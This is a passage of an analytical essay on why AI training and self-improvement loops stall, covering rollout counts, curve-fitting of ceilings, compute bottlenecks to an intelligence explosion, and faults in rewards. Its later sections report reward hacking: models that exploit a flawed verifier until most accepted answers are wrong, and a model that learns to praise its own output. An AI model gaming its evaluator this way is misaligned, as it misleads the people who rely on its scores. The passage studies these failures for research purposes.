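Here η is the learning rate and N is the number of rollouts. G is the contribution of the sampled answers and is never negative. S is the probability-weighted sum of the sampled answers' rewards, so it is positive when the correct answers outweigh the wrong ones. U⁺ and U⁻ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the unsampled correct and unsampled wrong answers. If S is positive and U⁺ is large enough, the whole bracket becomes negative, and the update makes the model worse at the problem it has just practised.

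More rollouts shrink this harmful term because they leave fewer likely answers unsampled. A correct answer that the model gives 1% of the time has an 85% chance of being missed with 16 rollouts and a 0.6% chance with 512. The derivation is greatly simplified, since it covers a single update and treats each answer as one token. In a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, correct answers stopped losing probability once the number of rollouts was large.

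Whether the original stall was a compute limit depends on what we count as compute. Adding steps brought little improvement, so running the old settings for longer on more GPUs would not have fixed it. Adding rollouts per problem brought more improvement with the same compute or less, so the loop had enough total compute but divided it badly. Liu and colleagues call the plateau an artefact of insufficient exploration, which seems a better description than a shortage of compute.

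The experiment does not isolate exploration, because BroRL's batch was also eight times larger than ProRL's. ProRL used 512 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts per update, while BroRL used 128 problems with 512 rollouts each, or 65,536. Liu and colleagues also raised the learning rate to match the larger batch. In the ScaleRL experiments, larger batches raised the ceiling too, while changing the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 at a fixed batch size had little effect. A run with 4,096 problems and 16 rollouts each would match BroRL's batch size and show how much of the gain came from the batch alone. Liu and colleagues tested no value between 16 and 512 rollouts per problem, so the number at which the gains fade is unknown.

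*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports a pattern that may reconcile the two results. The best number of rollouts per problem rises with the compute budget, then levels off at a point that depends on the model and the problems. Sampling more problems is better when few training steps are available, and rollouts per problem become more valuable as the number of steps grows. A setting that was right at the start of a long run can therefore cause a stall later.

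### When a ceiling looks like slow growth

An estimate of A depends on the curve fitted to the data, at least until the run is nearly over. For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues compared their own curve with a power law, another common choice. The power law put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and at 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours. Their own curve gave 0.645 both times, and the rest of the run showed that this was right.

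Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found a case with no consistent winner. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics with some programming. To the scores from the first 200 steps they fitted the curve with a ceiling and also a curve without one:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line equals the starting score. On this line, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. The two curves fitted almost equally well on five benchmarks, where their R² (the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for) differed by at most 0.04. Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the line, while the mixed run flattened and stayed closer to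 the curve with a ceiling.

An S-shaped curve and a straight line are hard to tell apart because the middle of the S-shaped curve is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. In a run with B = 1 and a total gain of 40 points, compute rises more than fivefold between 30% and 70% of that gain, yet the tangent at the midpoint is never off by more than half a point over that range. One doubling of compute past the 70% point, the line is about 2.5 points too high, and after two doublings it is about 6 points too high. The sensible test is therefore to fit both curves, find the compute at which they differ by clearly more than the noise, and continue the run to that point.

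Without such a test, a fitted ceiling can be almost meaningless. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the mathematics run rose from 29.4% to 35.3% in 200 steps, and the best-fitting ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. The mixed run reached 36.7%. Its fitted ceiling was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in steps, so the same scores imply that the run would have either about 12 points left to gain or about 1. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values do not establish long-run ceilings.

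Forecasts are more reliable when they extrapolate to only slightly more compute. The fits of Cheng and colleagues held for up to about twice the compute in mathematics and for the average over benchmarks, but were less reliable for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues confirmed theirs to two or nearly three times the compute, on problems of the same kind as those used in training. These results don't support a forecast for ten times the compute.

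Slow growth without a ceiling can also look like a plateau. If each doubling adds three points, 10% more compute adds only 0.4. The ProRL continuation went from 3,000 steps to 3,535, less than a quarter of a doubling, so growth at that rate would have added 0.7 points. The actual gains were 0.3 in mathematics, 0.7 in programming and 0.2 on reasoning puzzles. The fall on the puzzles after the first 225 extra steps suggests a real problem, but the programming scores match what slow, steady growth would produce. Showing that more steps don't help would require at least doubling them.

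### More pretraining

A reinforcement-learning loop may stall at a level that depends on its starting model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they could repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The main comparison covers 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining.

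Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts moves in games it has not seen. Among models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, those with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles. The rank correlation strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning grew. More extensively pretrained models also gained more from each tenfold increase in compute.

Shen and colleagues could estimate the ceiling for only ten runs of a model with 20 million parameters, because the larger models never came close to levelling off. Across those ten runs, the fitted ceiling ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. The model size and training recipe were the same throughout, so a loop can have little left to gain from more training steps and still need much more pretraining. The evidence about ceilings is narrow because it comes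 from very small models that only play chess. In a further experiment with a billion-parameter language model and mathematics problems, lower pretraining loss again went with higher scores at a given amount of reinforcement learning, but the experiment did not yield estimates of the ceiling.

Whether pretraining or reinforcement learning is shorter of compute also depends on the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. The answer also depends on the score used. More reinforcement learning kept raising pass@1, but for the larger models it left pass@16 nearly flat, and extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more.

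More pretraining adds new human data as well as compute, so it doesn't test compute alone. One way to separate the two would be to continue pretraining with the same amount of compute on games the model has already seen. If that raised the final score as much as new games did, the loop was short of compute, and if only new games helped, it was short of outside information. The ScaleRL experiments avoid this problem for training steps because they added compute by repeating the same problems.

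Changing to a larger model has a similar drawback. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute, but the two models differ in pretraining as well as size.

### More trials in a search loop

More compute lets a search loop run more trials, so the test is whether more trials would find more improvements. The best-known example of such a loop is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the edit only if the model predicts held-out text better. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. Schmid reports in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

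In a second round, Karpathy cut the time further, to 1.65 hours. He said on Hacker News that he had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project in which people compete to train a small model quickly. The agent came back with changes to the model's architecture as well as better settings. Because the second round combined more trials with new outside information, we can't tell from the result which of them mattered.

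Prime Intellect's 10,000-trial experiment and Karpathy's 700-trial experiment differ too much to show how results change with the number of trials, though Schmid writes that the company scaled "the same loop". In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours over two weeks to try to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. They could change only the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), its schedules, the starting weights and some settings. Karpathy's agent had a different task and could also change the architecture, and its result is in hours rather than steps.

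The figures in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* show progress slowing. The best public record was 3,225 steps when the agents began. Both agents got below 3,035 in the second phase, and in the third phase one reached 2,930 and the other 2,950. The human baseline in the final comparison was 2,990, so the best result from about 10,000 trials was 2% lower.

Slowing of this kind is what we should expect from trials alone. Suppose every trial were an independent draw from the same pool of ideas. The expected number of times that a trial sets a new record is then

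1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

This comes to about 7 records after 700 trials and 10 after 10,000, so fourteen times as many trials would add fewer than three. A good search loop should set more records than this, because each edit builds on earlier ones and the agent learns from its failures. If a loop does no better, its improver is in effect drawing at random from a fixed pool, and running more trials is an inefficient way to help it.

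A streak of failures is also weak evidence that a search has no improvements left to find. Autoresearch found roughly one lasting improvement in every 35 trials. At that rate, 100 failures in a row would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

More compute can improve how a loop searches, as well as let it run more trials. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on GPU clusters, gave autoresearch 16 GPUs, and it ran about 910 experiments in eight hours. The agent had tried one change at a time on one GPU, but with 16 it tested 10 to 13 combinations at once, which can reveal pairs of changes that help only together. The loss fell by 2.9%, but without a run of 910 sequential experiments for comparison, we can't tell how much the parallel search contributed.

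There is better evidence that a shortage of ideas limited the Prime Intellect agents. According to a company post quoted by Trendshift, a site that tracks software projects, neither agent improved on the baseline in a phase where every idea had to pass a novelty check. In an August 2026 follow-up, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access and compared many models on a similar task. Some, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, did far better than the others. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method.

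A cleaner test for a stalled search loop would start several copies from the same point and change one thing in each. One copy would get ten times as many trials, another a stronger improver, and a third a fresh supply of published ideas. If only the extra trials restart progress, the loop was short of search compute.

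## Whether compute limits AI research as a whole

The largest self-improvement loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, has not stalled. But AI companies have kept adding compute, so nobody has observed this loop with a fixed supply. Researchers disagree about what would happen if the supply stopped growing while AI systems took over more of the research. Some think progress could still accelerate, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Others expect progress to continue without accelerating, because testing new ideas requires compute.

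### Labour, compute and the elasticity of substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the dispute as an equation for A, the quality of a laboratory's algorithms:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the cognitive labour of people and AI systems, and F combines the two into research effort. The exponent φ describes how much easier or harder past progress makes it to find further improvements, λ accounts for duplicated work among parallel researchers, and θ is a constant. L can grow on fixed hardware because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher.

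For F they use a standard function from economics:

F(K, L) = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ%.

Suppose K and L both start at 1, γ is one half, and labour rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. With σ = 0.5, research effort becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.82. With σ = 2, it becomes (0.5 + 0.5√10)², or 4.33.

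| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 0.9 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.94 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 16.6 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | No ceiling |

When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling of γ^(σ/(σ−1)) × K, which depends only on compute. The algorithms keep improving, but near the ceiling, extra AI labour no longer speeds up that improvement. Lasting acceleration would then require φ > 1, in which case a constant team of human researchers would also have been enough to produce it, and Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

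A ceiling may still be too high to matter for a long time, as the column for σ = 0.9 shows. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying that the length of any acceleration depends on how strongly the two inputs complement each other, and that Epoch knew of no good estimate of this.

An elasticity of 1 or more does not guarantee acceleration either. If the elasticity is above 1, acceleration requires φ + λ > 1, which is the same as a return to research, λ/(1 − φ), greater than 1. If it is exactly 1, that return must first be multiplied by labour's share, and the product must exceed 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates that put the return at about 1 and compute's share at two thirds. The product is then about a third, far below the 1 needed for acceleration on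 fixed hardware.

### The estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If laboratories responded by shifting strongly towards compute, then compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The estimate from 27 yearly observations was σ = 2.58.

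They then tried a second version of the model, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute. This version gave σ = −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

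| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All 27, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. The 0.89 estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so it is compatible with values on either side of 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.65, so it doesn't establish which side the value is on either.

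The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu assumed, from one press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. An error in this ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. The second version is especially sensitive to such a change because it effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Its value of σ depends in practice on how headcount moved with prices, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

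There is also some evidence against the first version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. However, a low σ for raw compute is hard to reconcile with the history of the field. The function is symmetric in its two inputs, so with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited compute would only double the research effort of a fixed staff. Laboratories would then have gained little by letting compute grow faster than headcount, yet they did so. A low σ is more plausible if experiments have to grow along with the models.

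### Whether small experiments are enough

Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a key crux, because the most important algorithmic advances might need a lot of compute to show their value. Suppose a laboratory can predict the result of a full-size experiment by running one a thousandth of the size. The compute for one full-size experiment is then enough for 1,000 useful ones. If AI researchers learned to use experiments a tenth of that size, the effect in Whitfill and Wu's second version would be the same as having ten times more research compute.

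Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that workarounds are plausible both for scarce experiments and for training runs that take months. It concludes that the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even on fixed hardware.

Past progress gives some support to the view that compute limits AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a finding that algorithmic progress in pretraining was worth a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches 100.

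But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs. Under a long compute freeze, people and AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs. Past data can't show how well that search would go, because compute was growing throughout.

### How much research each gain in capability returns

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, ask whether AI capabilities could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. In their main calibration, this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

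return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. ECI rises by about 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural log of efficiency, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

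Recent progress appears to fall short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. Spread over 16 points, that gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency produces only about 0.6% more research effort, so the loop amplifies the effect of outside investment but cannot sustain an acceleration by itself.

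This conclusion is fragile. The tripling of efficiency refers to pretraining alone, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimated tenfold gain per year for the whole development process. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which recent progress would exceed. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

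The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI probably became more useful with each release. The three quantities may change over time. If experiments are scarce and σ is below 1, the research effort gained per point will eventually fall, so a laboratory could pass the threshold, speed up for a while and drop below it again. Whitfill and Cunningham write in a later note that they don't find the evidence for such a bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

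### What the laboratories report

AI labour and compute have grown together at the leading laboratories, which makes their reports hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) assessed how far AI had sped up the company's own research. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the main figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) ("Google announces self-improving AI"). AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input. The company's capability index, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April and by 0.118 after.

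The difference between those two rates was not statistically significant, and Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its research. But the later rate is 30% higher, so the data do not rule out a substantial speed-up. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's head, gave a different account the next month. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, he told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement explained the faster development and better performance of Google's models. The two accounts partly cover different periods, since he was also discussing models released after Argon. The interview is weak evidence against a compute limit because Google's parent company also expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and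 related projects in 2026, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared code base. The number of lines merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But Chen and colleagues note that choosing research problems remained a bottleneck.

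The gains look smaller in measures closer to the quality of the models. Lines of code rose eightfold, but engineers reported a fourfold rise in productivity. The nonprofit evaluator METR found that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The three figures cover different periods, but we would expect this pattern if faster coding left other parts of the research as slow as before. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, relays two objections to METR's study, that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version and that its spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its capabilities. If compute spending did grow that fast, the doubling does not show that AI labour can replace compute.

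### Lambert's friction argument

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that AI research is limited by coordination and judgement as well as by compute. He accepts that AI will automate much of the engineering but expects three kinds of friction to prevent a takeoff. First, agents can automate only research that is too narrow, because they are good at improving a single metric, while a leading model needs many qualities to improve together. Second, adding agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, because similar models propose similar ideas and wait for the same few people to direct them. Third, company leaders will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute.

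Lambert illustrates the second friction with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a share s of the work can be divided among n workers and the rest cannot, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/n)

With s = 0.9, four agents make the work 3.1 times faster, 40 make it 8.2 times faster and 400 make it 9.8 times faster. No number of agents can make it more than ten times faster. The speedup follows the research-effort formula with σ = 0.5, where the work that cannot be divided takes the place of compute.

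An experiment by METR is consistent with this. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model and found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run.

One reply to Lambert is that the share of work that only people can do may shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as complementary tasks and lets better technology reduce the human-only share. In the Amdahl example, cutting the indivisible share from 10% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. The model deliberately leaves out compute bottlenecks, so it applies to Lambert's point about human supervision but not the one about experiments.

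Lambert also appeals to a "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even when each improvement takes more work. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, but research capacity triples in between, each one arrives in two thirds of the time. On fixed hardware, that extra capacity would have to come from better software. A reader of Lambert's essay suggests that progress could also come from better models writing better training data, especially in mathematics and programming. That would help most where answers are easy to check, but Lambert's doubts are mainly about research judgement, which is hard to check.

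### Observations that would separate the views

The most direct evidence would come from a laboratory that held its experiment compute fixed for a year while better software steadily increased its AI labour. If σ is well below 1, research effort should rise and then level off, and if σ is above 1, it should keep rising. The laboratory would have to fix experiment compute separately from the compute that runs its agents, because moving chips between the two might itself slow research.

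A slowdown during the freeze could also mean that ideas were getting harder to find. To check this, the laboratory could give some teams more experiment compute partway through. If compute was the bottleneck, those teams should speed up sharply.

Leading companies are unlikely to freeze their compute for an experiment, but they could give research teams randomly chosen budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour and compute this way, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. They also suggest the even cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

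However, doubling the labour is too small a change to tell the views apart. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, a difference that noise would easily hide. Ten times the labour raises it by 82% if σ is 0.5 and by 333% if σ is 2. Many laboratories could run ten times as many agents for a trial, though few could hire ten times as many people.

A laboratory could also estimate how many discoveries still work at larger scale by taking a random sample of the improvements that agents found on small models and testing each one at 10 and 100 times the compute. If most of them still worked, small experiments could replace many large ones, and a fixed supply of chips would support much more research.

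Laboratories could get some evidence from their existing records by comparing the pace of progress with the growth of experiment compute. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled while its experiment compute grew no faster than before, AI labour would be the more likely cause, but if its compute growth rate also doubled, the extra compute might explain the whole change.

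## Testing for a fault in the reward

A loop with enough compute can still stall because its evaluator no longer rewards real improvements. People often call this a "reward shaping" problem, though that term has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning.

### Reward shaping in the strict sense

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to the true one so that a system learns faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The safe bonus for moving from s to s′ is

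F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these potentials cancel if the run never ends or ends in a state with potential zero. The total depends only on the starting state, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form can make a worse policy optimal, unless we know more about the environment.

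Suppose a robot must walk three steps along a corridor to a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.9. Its designer gives it a bonus of 0.4 for every step towards the goal and no penalty for a step back. Walking straight there earns 0.81 for the goal and 1.08 in bonuses, or 1.89 in total. Stepping forwards and back forever earns 0.4 on every second step, for a total of 0.4/(1 − 0.81), or 2.11, so the robot gets more reward if it never reaches the goal.

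Now let Φ be −0.4 times the distance to the goal. The first step forward earns 0.48, and stepping back loses 0.28. Walking straight to the goal and pacing back and forth for ever both collect exactly 1.2 in bonuses, so the direct route's total is higher by the 0.81 it earns at the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm reported an example of the unsafe version in 1998. They rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop that earned the bonus repeatedly. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures like this to bonuses that lack the safe form.

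Verma's software-repair run gave partial credit for running commands and producing edits. This credit isn't potential-based either, since a model can keep earning it by repeating those actions without fixing anything. A safer bonus would use the number of passing tests as the potential, so that breaking a test would lose about as much reward as fixing it gained. However, the theorem on potential-based rewards guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, and a limited training run may still fail to find it.

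People discussing stalled loops usually use "reward shaping" to mean any fault in the reward. Four such faults are common, and each leaves different signs in the logs.

### Groups of rollouts that carry no signal

Under GRPO's formula for advantages, the model learns nothing from a group in which all 16 rollouts are correct. If 8 of the 16 are correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

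| Correct out of 16 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

In GRPO, the advantage of a correct rollout is √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a lone success therefore gets disproportionate weight in the update. If that success was a lucky guess, the update reinforces bad reasoning most strongly.

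The model's weights can keep changing even when no group carries a signal, so weight changes are not evidence that the model is learning from the reward. Many training methods add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting version. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which a small model had got all 512 rollouts right or all 512 wrong. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates.

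A better measure is the share of groups with mixed results, which *LEEPS* (2026) calls the non-trivial ratio. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with a larger share of all-wrong groups performed worse, though harder tasks or a weaker model could explain both. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to an intervention. Its method, which gives harder problems more weight, kept a larger fraction of tasks producing at least one correct rollout and continued to improve where standard methods stalled.

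All-wrong groups can also mean that the loop samples too few rollouts, the problem BroRL addressed. One test is to sample a few hundred rollouts on some of the tasks that always fail. If a few succeed, more rollouts may restart learning. Otherwise, the model probably needs easier tasks or partial credit.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

An evaluator usually measures a proxy that rises with quality at first but that the model can also raise in other ways. Reward hacking means optimising the proxy at the expense of quality. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured this in five repeated runs, using an evaluator that accepted many wrong answers. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers it accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Wrong answers rose from 56% to 98% of those accepted.

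This took only 320 rollouts per run. But the evaluator was badly flawed from the start, so the experiment does not show how quickly a model would exploit a rare error.

A fault in the reward shows up in the logs as a training reward that rises while the score on an independent test stays flat or falls, as in the post-training loop of Shi and colleagues. We can often find the fault earlier by reading the answers that the evaluator scores highest. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) did this for a method in which a teacher model scores a student's own answers. The study sorted the student's initial answers into ten groups by the teacher's score and checked each group for correctness, length and repetition. In the setting that later collapsed, some rare, pathological answers had high scores, and training made them common. Masking those answers allowed the student to recover,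 which is good evidence that the scores had caused the collapse.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent, and a second model judges the predictions. The first model learned to raise its reward by praising its own output. The developers then added a rule-based verifier for the parts with a checkable answer, where self-praise does not raise the reward.

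### Training that uses up variety

Even an accurate reward can remove the variety that further improvement needs. Verma describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful attempts narrows the model's choices, so the model finds fewer new successes and the next update reinforces an even smaller set.

The usual measure of this variety is entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and about 2.3 when ten tokens are equally likely. In 2025, Cui and colleagues reported that performance in many training runs followed a simple law:

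R = −a·eᴴ + b

R is the score, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. The score can rise only while entropy falls, and it reaches its maximum of b − a when entropy hits zero. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.65, the maximum is 0.50. The score is 0.24 at an entropy of 1, 0.40 at 0.5 and 0.48 at 0.1, which leaves only 0.02 to gain. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes the constant a as the efficiency with which the model converts entropy into performance.

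If the law described cause and effect, keeping entropy up should delay the plateau. Later experiments had mixed results. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), Clip-Higher, a setting that lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each update, prevented entropy from collapsing, but performance still stalled. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the same kind of setting and found worse mathematics scores both when entropy collapsed and when it grew out of control. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work that improved performance while deliberately reducing entropy, and asks whether entropy has any direct effect on performance.

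Entropy also depends on choices that have little to do with the reward. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), these include the clipping of large updates, the reuse of old rollouts and the diversity of the training data. Low entropy is therefore a reason to test whether the loop has run out of variety, but isn't enough to show that it has.

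The law's exact form is open to challenge as well. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models training as a shift of probability among a fixed set of solution strategies and derives

b − R = a·e^(H/κ)

where b is now the success rate of the best strategy, and κ is larger when few strategies come close to it. Cui's law is the case κ = 1. To halve the remaining shortfall b − R, the model must give up κ ln 2 of entropy, which is 0.69 when κ is 1 and 1.39 when κ is 2. Assuming κ = 1 without checking could therefore put the ceiling in the wrong place. Entropy can even rise before it falls, if the best strategies are rare at the start.

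Liu also proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. Suppose one strategy solves problems A and B, another solves only C, and training raises the model's use of the A-and-B strategy from 60% to 90%. Average pass@1 rises from 53% to 63%, while pass@8 falls from 99% to 86%. The result doesn't hold if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, because the model can then switch to it without lowering its success rate on any problem. It also doesn't cover training that creates new strategies, since Liu assumes a fixed set.

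The most informative sign in the logs is therefore a combination of entropy close to zero, few groups with mixed results, and a score at large k that falls while pass@1 holds steady. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) reports that on such a plateau, more than 99% of token probabilities changed by less than 0.06 after an update.

### A judge no better than the model it judges

Some loops use the model itself, or a similar one, to decide which answers to learn from. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied loops in which a model checks its own answers, filters or reweights them according to the result, and trains on what remains. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from model f, and J(f_w) their average quality after the filter. The generation-verification gap is

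gap = J(f_w) − J(f)

If a model is right with probability p, and its judge accepts a share c of the right answers and a share d of the wrong ones, then

J(f_w) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.4, c = 0.8 and d = 0.4, the filter raises accuracy from 40% to 57%, a gap of 17 points. If c equals d, the gap is zero however strict the judge is, and the loop gains nothing by training on filtered rather than unfiltered output.

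Song and colleagues measured the gap across several families of models. When adjusted for how much room was left to improve, it grew steadily with pretraining compute. When models checked one another's answers, the gap widened with a stronger verifier and narrowed with a stronger generator. There was almost no gap on trivia questions, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. Sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models could take advantage of this.

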